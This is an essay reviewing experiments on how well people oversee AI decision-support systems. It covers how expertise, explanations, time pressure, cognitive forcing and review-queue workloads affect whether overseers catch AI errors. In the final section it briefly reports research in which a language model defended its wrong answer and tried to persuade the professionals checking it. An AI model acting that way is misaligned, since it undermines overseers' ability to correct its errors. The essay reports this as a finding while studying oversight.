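Here *s* is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer would also have made on her own, and *d* is the chance that she notices one she would not have made. The formula assumes that she never notices a shared error. In an invented example, two AIs each get 100 of 1,000 loan applications wrong:

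| | Unfamiliar reasoning | Familiar reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the officer would also have made | 20 | 60 |
| Other errors | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of noticing each of the other errors | 60% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 48 | 36 |

The officer is much better at noticing departures from familiar reasoning, but she catches fewer errors because there are fewer departures to notice. At these detection rates, familiar reasoning would be safer only if she shared fewer than about 47 of the 100 errors.

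None of the experiments measured both quantities. The melanoma study comes closest because its AI was sometimes wrong, but some clinicians who agreed with a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake unaided. To tell which clinicians the AI misled, researchers would have to compare each clinician's answers with and without the AI on the images the AI got wrong.

MUFASA's replay method could test this directly. Researchers could record experienced controllers' solutions in a simulator, including some that would bring aircraft too close together, and later show each controller her own unsafe solutions as advice, mixed with safe ones. Other unsafe advice would contain slips the controller had not made, such as a turn in the wrong direction. Half the controllers would see reasons modelled on their own, and half would see unfamiliar ones. If familiar reasons helped controllers catch the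 slips without making them miss more of their own mistakes, the case for imitation would be strong. If familiar reasons helped with the slips but made controllers miss more of their own mistakes, the right design would depend on which kind of error the real AI makes more often and which does more harm.

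## Do experts and novices need different explanations?

An explanation can use the overseer's own terms only if she already has terms for the task. An experienced dermatologist does, but a medical student looking at her first melanoma may not. Many experiments on explanations have tested lay people, so their results may not apply to professionals.

### Two opposite predictions

Expertise could make an explanation more useful or less necessary. If an AI outlines a rib on an X-ray and labels it a tumour, an experienced radiologist will recognise the mistake at once, while a student may not. But the radiologist might have seen from the X-ray alone that there was no tumour, in which case she learned nothing from the outline.

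Research on learning gives another reason to expect experts to gain less. Detailed guidance often helps beginners, but it can slow people who already know the material, because they have to read it and reconcile it with what they know. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. In a full reversal, guidance that helps beginners makes experts do worse.

The earlier rule for when an explanation is worth reading can accommodate both predictions. It used *q*, the chance that the explanation exposes an error the overseer would otherwise have missed. This has two parts:

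*q* = (chance that she misses the error on her own) × (chance that the explanation then reveals it to her)

Expertise lowers the first part and raises the second. With invented numbers:

| | Beginner | Some experience | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error on her own | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Explanation then reveals it | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| *q* | 9% | 20% | 8% |

In this case, people with intermediate expertise benefit most from the explanation. Novices can't use it and experts rarely need it, so an experiment that compared only novices and experts would find almost no difference in how much it helped them.

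### Arrows on X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but with much less training. Each doctor saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, and the researchers analysed six of them. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

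| | Internal and emergency medicine | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 117 | 106 |
| Gain in accuracy from the arrows | 5.7 points (*p* = 0.042) | 3.4 points (*p* = 0.120) |
| Accuracy with arrows and "AI" advice | 86.8% | 94.6% |

The gain was significant only for the non-radiologists, but this doesn't show that they gained more than the radiologists. A rough calculation from the two *p*-values suggests that a difference this large between the groups' gains would arise by chance about half the time. The radiologists also had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them too.

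All the advice was correct, so a doctor's accuracy was just how often she agreed with it. The arrows may have helped doctors see the problem or only made the advice more convincing. An earlier experiment with the same X-rays, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), included some wrong advice, which doctors often failed to reject. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Neither experiment tested what happens when arrows support a wrong diagnosis.

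### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists' experience affects their response to wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
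|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested the tool only on those cases would have seen little reason to prefer an experienced overseer. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, although even the most experienced got more ratings wrong than right.

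Explanations may widen this gap. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, in which lay people who saw explanations became more prone to automation bias, while experienced primary care doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. The effect could be smaller within a profession, since junior and senior radiologists differ much less in expertise than lay people and doctors do.

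Inexperienced people can also be too reluctant to accept good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care doctors and medical students on diagnosing ear infections with a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, followed by the least experienced doctors. Telling them to trust the AI less would reduce the first error and increase the second.

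Experts are more independent, but they may not be much better at knowing when to be. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what clinicians did when their first diagnosis differed from an AI's:

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 66% | 84% | 80% |
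| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as the senior residents, but more than half of their rejections left them with a wrong diagnosis. The AI was very accurate on these images. Across all three groups, 96% of the AI diagnoses that clinicians accepted were right, so the professors would probably have done better by accepting its advice more often. With a less accurate AI, rejecting its advice this often could have been an advantage.

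Experts can also gain as much as non-experts. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' disease would be brought under control, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a feature-based explanation. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 68% to 83% for the specialists and from 77% to 90% for the others. The doctors saw the prediction and explanation together, so the gain may have come entirely from the prediction.

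### Controllers who preferred just the answer

The European project ARTIMATION came closer to testing expertise reversal. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues report a simulation with 21 participants. The methods section lists 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training, but the abstract reverses the two numbers.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic that was heading for a conflict. They then had up to a minute to study an AI's solution before drawing their own. The solution came in one of three displays:

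- **Black box**: only the proposed routes and the instructions to give each aircraft.
- **Heat map**: the same, with green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict.
- **Storyboard**: a series of pictures showing how the solution would unfold, an alternative, and the last moment at which the controller could act.

The experts found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map (*p* = 0.021) or the storyboard (*p* = 0.002). In interviews, all 11 preferred it, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. The students showed no significant preference in their ratings. They also trusted the solutions more than the experts did and found all three displays more acceptable.

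This is half of an expertise reversal, because the experts disliked the extra detail but there is no sign that it helped the students. The experts may also have preferred the black box because it looked like the tools they already used. On a measure based on brain activity, their immediate reaction to the storyboard seemed more favourable than their reaction to the black box, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.088).

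The interviews suggest a more important difference. Experts compared the AI's solution with their own and assumed theirs was better unless shown otherwise. Students gave the two solutions equal weight, and more often said they doubted their own when the AI's was different. Students may therefore need help forming their own view before an explanation can help them judge the AI's. Two controllers warned that trainees who used such tools too early might copy the AI's strategies before developing their own.

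The project measured opinions and agreement, not whether anyone caught an AI error, so it can't show whether the experts' preference for the black box would have made them better or worse overseers.

### The study of 140 radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that a hospital couldn't use radiologists' experience to decide who should use AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between her estimate and a reference value on a scale from 0 to 100, and her gain as the fall in error when she had the AI.

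Individual gains ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points. A perfect predictor that split the radiologists at the median gain would have produced halves with average gains of +0.47 and −0.36. The researchers tried to predict who belonged in each half from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other by 0.09, so these facts did not predict who would gain more.

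Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, and found that skill didn't significantly predict gain either. Measuring both on the same cases makes weak radiologists appear to benefit most. A radiologist who misjudges some X-rays by bad luck when working alone will probably do better on them next time, even if the AI is no help. When the same cases were used for both, each extra point of error without the AI appeared to bring 0.36 points of extra gain. This bias affects studies that group doctors by test performance, but not those that group them by years in the job.

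The AI's errors mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, they got worse by 16.8 points.

An overall gain can combine a benefit when the AI is right with a loss when it is wrong, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the mammogram experiment, where experience did make a difference. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time. A beginner gains 15 points when it is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, for an overall gain of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 40 = 4. An expert gains 10 and loses 20, for the same overall gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, but the beginner is a much worse safeguard against the AI's errors. The radiologists in the larger study were also all qualified, so experience had less room to matter than in a comparison with students.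 They saw only probabilities, so the study can't show who would have gained from explanations.

Other research has not settled the question. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors stand to gain most from a correct alert and lose most from a wrong one, but the emergency medicine specialists in that study also improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review of clinical AI, found the most consistent effects for whether the AI was right and how clinicians felt about AI beforehand, and less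 consistent effects for expertise and explainability.

### How AI gets in the way of expertise

Experts may gain little from explanations because the system gives them no way to use what they know. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed human factors research and studied how scientists work with AI developers. She concludes that introducing AI often makes it harder for experts to use their expertise and fits poorly with how they work. Explanations then fail to fix these problems, and experts dismiss them as too technical or irrelevant to the task.

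One of her examples is an AI that flags unemployed people at risk of staying out of work for a long time. Suppose an experienced adviser normally starts by talking to the client, and notices that he has lost confidence or no longer has childcare. With the AI, the adviser starts with a risk score based on his age, last job and months without work. The explanation shows how much each factor contributed to the score. It doesn't help her find out about the childcare, and if she does find out, the screen may have nowhere to record it.

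The two complaints call for different remedies. If an explanation is too technical, designers can use plainer language or train people to read it, but plainer language won't help if the explanation is irrelevant. The adviser may understand that age counted for 20 points and still learn nothing about what this client needs.

Interviews with doctors support this. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI for judging how far a cancer has spread, the explanation that followed clinical reasoning won the most trust, although it took more mental effort. A more abstract explanation often undermined trust. A third let doctors verify individual lesions, which helped them find local errors but not errors in how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. A doctor checking the whole diagnosis would need information about both the lesions and how the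 AI combined them. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why the AI had flagged a patient as high risk, but not all wanted explanations, and most looked for them only in some cases.

This research helps explain why experts ignore explanations. It is weaker evidence about which explanations would improve their oversight, because people often prefer explanations that help them less.

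### Knowing the job and knowing the AI

Simkute also describes a growing gap between newer experts, who understand AI but have less experience of the job, and older ones, for whom the reverse is true. A single label such as "expert" or "novice" hides this difference. At least three things vary between overseers:

| | What it affects | Help that might suit someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the domain | Whether she can judge the case herself | Reference cases, and what to look for |
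| Experience with this AI | Whether she knows where it tends to fail | Examples of its past mistakes |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | Whether she works through an explanation | Unclear |

A senior radiologist on her first day with a new tool may badly need to know that it often mistakes skin folds for a collapsed lung, but she doesn't need arrows showing her what a collapsed lung looks like. A junior colleague who has used the tool for a year may already know about the skin folds and still need the arrows.

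Researchers have rarely measured experience with a particular AI. Yu and colleagues asked about AI tools in general and gave every participant training and example predictions from the AI in the experiment, which would have reduced any differences between participants. In the X-ray experiment with arrows, doctors who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, but the advice was always right, so this means only that they agreed with it more.

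An overseer may not learn an AI's weaknesses just by using it for longer. She needs to find out when it was wrong, just as she needs feedback to develop trustworthy intuition about her patients. Without that feedback, she may get used to accepting the AI's answers, as people did over 50 decisions in one of Zhang's experiments.

### Does personality matter?

Researchers have studied need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, more than any other trait. They measure it with a short questionnaire in which people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. It seems plausible that people who enjoy thinking would get more out of explanations, and that others would need simpler ones.

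Cau and Spano tested this in their loan experiment, splitting participants at the median score into 143 with a low need for cognition and 145 with a high one. Among those who saw explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = 0.78) or mental effort (*p* = 0.47). Using exact scores instead made no difference. Both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and confidence last. The researchers had expected people with a low need for cognition to pay more attention to the prediction and confidence than to the explanation.

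Earlier results had been mixed. Cau and Spano describe an experiment with music recommendations in which explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and those with a high need less confident. A follow-up found no such effect. In a nutrition task, people with a high need for cognition generally did better under cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept AI advice. But the maze experiments and a more recent study of job applications found no link between need for cognition and overreliance.

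In another paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from the loan and job experiments and did find an effect. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied it less often if they saw an explanation of the particular case than if they saw a more general one, such as a rule. People with a high need for cognition showed the opposite pattern. If this is right, giving everyone the same type of explanation would make one of the groups more likely to copy the AI's mistakes.

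There are good reasons to doubt it. The result comes from only 133 decisions and just passes the usual threshold (*p* = 0.041). The loan experiment included a single case in which the AI was both wrong and unsure, so that half of the evidence depends on how people read one application. The published figures also disagree:

| | Rates given in the text | Rates implied by the statistical model (job task) |
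|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% falls to 11% | 81% falls to 62% |
| High need for cognition | 17% rises to 24% | 67% rises to 80% |

The direction is the same in both columns, but a designer couldn't tell from them whether overreliance was a minor problem or the normal response.

Other traits have even less support. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) studied several personal differences, including whether people decide by hunches or by a thorough search for information. Lay people rated six kinds of explanation, and their ratings varied with the person and the situation. But they were imagining decisions about themselves, such as being refused a loan. Someone refused a loan wants to understand or contest the decision, while an overseer has to find out whether it is wrong. The study also measured what people valued rather than what they did.

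The evidence therefore doesn't support tailoring explanations to personality. A bank that assigned its loan officers different screens based on a personality questionnaire would be relying on one fragile result, and could make some of them worse at catching errors. Matching explanations to domain expertise is better supported, because beginners are clearly more vulnerable to wrong advice. However, no experiment here shows that giving beginners a special explanation solves this problem.

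Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each person responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether she should use it. This avoids guessing from a CV or a questionnaire, but it takes many cases. If an overseer accepts 10 of 20 wrong outputs, her overreliance rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 100 wrong outputs, the margin falls to about 10 points. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would take 2,000 ordinary cases to produce 100 errors, so a hospital would have to add known errors to the test.

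## How does the time available change the use of explanations?

An overseer who catches planted errors in a relaxed test may miss the same errors on a busy afternoon. Experiments on this are easy to confuse, because researchers use the word "time" for three different things:

- **A deadline** comes from outside, such as two aircraft on converging paths or a target of 30 claims an hour.
- **Chosen time** is how long a person spends on a case when nobody is hurrying her.
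- **An imposed delay** is part of the design, such as a screen that withholds the AI's answer for 30 seconds.

A deadline can stop an overseer from checking even if she wants to. If she chooses to spend little time, she may have seen no need to check. An imposed delay gives her time to think, but she may not use it.

### What a fast decision can mean

Suppose a loan officer approves a recommendation in four seconds. The screen may have shown her exactly what she needed, she may have recognised a familiar kind of case, or she may not have looked. Other measures can tell these apart:

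| Reason for the fast decision | What else an experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Good fit between display and task | She is slower with other displays of the same facts, and she still rejects wrong outputs |
| Skilled recognition | Her own answer, recorded before she sees the AI's, is also fast and usually right |
| No checking | She accepts planted errors and can't say what the explanation contained |

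Decision times can also leave out work done earlier, as with the pilots who had studied nearby airports before the researchers started timing them.

### How long people look at explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time people chose to take. In the study, 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

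Half of the final answers came within 5.9 seconds of the suggestion. In some explanations of one case, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the clearly wrong answer. Of the people who were shown one of these explanations and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

That figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the case was the easiest of the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people took only about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Skipping an explanation that supports your own answer saves time, but it leaves little chance of catching a mistake that you and the AI have both made.

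The format affected both how long people took and how often they changed their minds when the AI disagreed:

| Explanation | Time, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The odds are very uncertain, with a plausible range for text of 2 to almost 22 times. The estimate of 6.5 is for people with no experience of AI, and it falls to about 1.8 for people with experience.

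Reading for longer did not make people much better at judging the AI. Among people without AI experience, those who saw text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people slowed down on difficult cases. A manager therefore could not have relied on slow decisions as a sign of careful work.

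### Fifty decisions in a row

People also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. In the experiment with 47 people mentioned earlier, from *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues arranged the 50 biographies in blocks of five. Each block had exactly one wrong AI answer, so they could track overreliance from block to block.

Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

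The other participants received one block at a time, at least an hour apart. They also sped up, from about 51 seconds to about 26. Zhang's dissertation reports that overreliance rose under both arrangements, but the original paper reports that in the short sessions, it rose among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among people who didn't.

If this exception is real, the explanations encouraged complacency. But each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so one person could change a group's rate for a block by about eight percentage points. The experiment also can't show whether people grew tired or came to trust an AI that was right four times out of five. Breaks would help with tiredness but not with misplaced trust. The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

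### What a deadline does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying if-then rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, which people could check against the rules.

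In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock, while others saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, although they could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out. In the table, an inferior medicine counts as half right for accuracy, and accepting one on the AI's advice counts as overreliance.

| Help | Accuracy: no clock / clock | Seconds per alien: no clock / clock | Overreliance: no clock / clock |
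|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI's answer shown at once | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Without time pressure, the three forms of AI help did not differ significantly on any measure. Under time pressure, asking people for their own answer first took 14 seconds longer per alien than showing the AI's answer immediately, but it reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points. The two-point difference in accuracy was not significant. At these speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes if she saw the AI's answer immediately, and about 22 if she had to answer first.

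Some of the extra overreliance may have been sensible. A hurried person who accepts a workable medicine is satisficing, much as the fire officers did, and the published rates don't separate these cases from those where people accepted a wrong medicine.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Once they had worked with the clock, they still answered faster and behaved much the same without it. An organisation that relaxes its targets for a week to test a new explanation may therefore still be measuring habits its staff learned under the old targets.

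Time pressure can also make people ignore an AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied how long people could study a case before answering and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

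One explanation for both sets of results is that hurried people keep the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. This fits what Swaroop and colleagues write about anchoring, in which people start from an initial answer and stop adjusting it sooner when time is short. It doesn't explain why overreliance also seemed to rise slightly under time pressure among people who had answered first, but in that case the time pressure applied to both stages.

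A more recent experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), gave people 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Some could use a large language model from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who started without it. With 30 minutes, they tended to write worse ones.

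In *presenting at CHI*, a University of Chicago news article, Fu calls this a complete reversal, but the paper describes the 30-minute result only as a trend. Fu also reports that, when given more time, people who had the model from the start added very few arguments of their own, while those who began alone added many more. The experiment measured essay grades, not how many AI errors people caught, but it suggests that extra time helps less when people begin with the AI's ideas.

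### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both ingredients, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

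- **On request**: the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- **Own answer first**: the person answered, saw the suggestion and explanation, and could then change her answer.
- **Wait**: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Other designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, or gave no AI help. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

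| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing offset a little less than half of the harm caused by wrong suggestions. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a non-significant drop. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from forming an answer or just from slowing down.

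People caught more of the AI's errors but were no more accurate overall, so they must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. Judging from the figures, their accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. A possible reason is Spillner and colleagues' finding that the longer people spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. This helps when the first answer is right, but it also makes people more likely to keep a wrong answer after the AI gives them the correct one.

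This experiment gives mixed evidence that users dislike cognitive forcing, although later papers, including Zhang's dissertation, cite it as evidence that they do. People rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task significantly harder, or trust the AI or want to use the system significantly less. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

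Results since then have depended on the setting. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared two ways of reading X-rays with an AI. People who gave their own diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, but they spent about as long on the task as people who saw its answer from the start. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

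A design's effect may depend more on what it makes people think about than on how much it slows them down. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group answered both kinds.

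The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the other questions did not help further and may have done harm. Yet people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful. A question about assumptions may work because it directs attention to a part of the plan that could be wrong, which a 30-second wait does not do.

### When someone interrupts

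Overseers often have to interrupt a case to answer a message or an alarm. Speier, Vessey and Valacich (2003), in *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation*, tested whether the effects of cognitive fit persist under interruptions. They gave 136 students production-planning problems with either tables or graphs. In half of the conditions, a message from "the manager" took over the screen four times during each problem, and the student had to complete a small task before returning to the problem.

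Interruptions made students faster on simple problems, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest that mild stress narrows attention to the facts that matter. On complex problems, where many facts matter, interruptions generally reduced accuracy, but the format made a difference:

| Complex problem | Table: uninterrupted / interrupted | Graph: uninterrupted / interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: rank possible sites by cost | 83% / 68% | 68% / 73% |
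| Spatial: plan production of four products | 50% / 40% | 60% / 48% |

Cognitive fit theory predicts that tables suit the symbolic problem. This was true for students who could work undisturbed, but interruptions removed the table's advantage. Ranking the sites from a table could take up to 18 calculations, and a student who lost her place might have had to repeat some of them, whereas with a graph she could look again. Interrupted students with tables also found the amount of information more overwhelming than any other group did.

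Speier and colleagues conclude that graphs are better for people who are interrupted during complex symbolic work. Their analysis supports a weaker claim, since they treat the 73% and 68% as comparable. In some earlier studies they review, people using tables or numbers similarly lost accuracy on complex tasks when time was limited.

None of these problems involved an AI. Still, a loan officer comparing many figures in a table might do better if the screen kept her place and marked the figures she had already checked. This would keep the table's exact values, which a graph would lose.

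### A review queue

An invented example shows how a workload target limits checking. A loan officer reviews AI recommendations, 10% of which are wrong. Opening a case and recording a decision takes one minute. Reading the full explanation and comparing it with the applicant's documents takes another four, and reveals 70% of the errors. If she skips this check, she accepts the recommendation. With *N* cases an hour, the share she can check is

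share checked = (60 ÷ *N* − 1) ÷ 4

up to a maximum of 100%. If she picks the cases to check at random, 1,000 cases containing 100 errors would turn out as follows:

| Cases per hour | Hours needed | Cases fully checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 35 |
| 30 | 33 | 250 | about 18 |
| 60 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

At 60 cases an hour, opening cases and recording decisions fill the whole hour, so even a much better explanation would make no difference. At 30 cases an hour, halving the checking time to two minutes would double the number of errors she catches. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they depend on her checking the last case of the day as carefully as the first.

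Now suppose the bank keeps the target at 30 an hour but shows the full explanation only for the 250 cases in which the AI is least confident. If those cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, she catches 42, more than she would by checking 500 cases at random. But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 250 cases contain only 25 errors and she catches about 18, the same as before. If the AI tends to be confident when it is wrong, she does worse than with random checks.

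The bank could also ask her to give her own answer first, but only in the doubtful cases. If this took 14 extra seconds per case, as it did with the aliens under time pressure, it would add about an hour to the 33 hours. Doing so for every case would add almost four. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for asking only in harder cases. Among the half of their participants who overrelied most, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure, but on easy puzzles it mainly added time. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a new test.

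Even when the flags work well, 40 errors remain among the 750 cases that nobody checks, and the bank would not know about them. The officer could instead check the 200 most doubtful cases and 50 chosen at random from the rest. If the 200 contain 54 errors, she would catch about 38 of them, plus two in the random sample, or 40 in total instead of 42. But the bank would begin to learn how often the AI is wrong in the less doubtful cases. Because the sample would find only about two errors per 1,000 cases processed, a reliable estimate would require many thousands of cases.

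## What changes when the AI writes its own explanations or acts as an agent?

Most of the explanations discussed so far came from a fixed method or from researchers, and each accompanied a single output. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can write their own reasons for any answer in the style of an expert. They can also run as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and may edit files, send messages or make payments.

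### Computed explanations and written rationales

Suppose an AI recommends refusing the €12,000 loan. A method such as SHAP would run the model on many altered versions of the application and measure how the output changes. The resulting weights may be a poor approximation, but they come from the model's behaviour, and repeating the calculation would give similar numbers.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4 wrote the rationales used in the experiment. It first wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a probability that the case met a given criterion. Each word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning influenced the probability. But the text was not a record of how the model reached its answer, and the same case could get a different rationale and probability on another run.

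A bank could partly test a rationale that cites the late instalment by deleting the instalment from the application and running the model again. If the model still recommends refusal and the new rationale cites the debt payments instead, the late instalment probably wasn't decisive. A loan officer who sees only the first rationale can't know this.

Good writing may also mislead an overseer. A colleague who writes a clear memo has usually thought about the case, but a language model can write just as clearly about a case it has misread. Asking it follow-up questions may not help. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to check a model's output, and the model defended its original answer and tried to persuade them to accept it.

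### The experiment with 228 evaluators

Lane and colleagues, a team led from Harvard Business School, tested written rationales at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They took 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on access to health care and had 228 people decide which should advance to the next round. Entries had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time.

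Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a rationale for each criterion. The table shows how often their 3,002 decisions matched the AI's. In the first column, the evaluators didn't know what the AI had recommended, so any match means they reached the same decision independently.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
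|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of the change. Adding a rationale made a significant difference only when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds (*p* = 0.006). Evaluators can check the application for a prototype more readily than they can verify that an entry is "good enough", so a well-written argument can more easily persuade them on the subjective question.

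The evaluators also had little time to check. The rationales ran to about 200 words per criterion, or 1,000 words per entry, and a timer on the screen counted down from two and a half minutes. Reading 1,000 words at an ordinary speed takes about four minutes, yet evaluators who saw rationales took no longer than those who didn't. They must have skimmed the rationales, the application or both.

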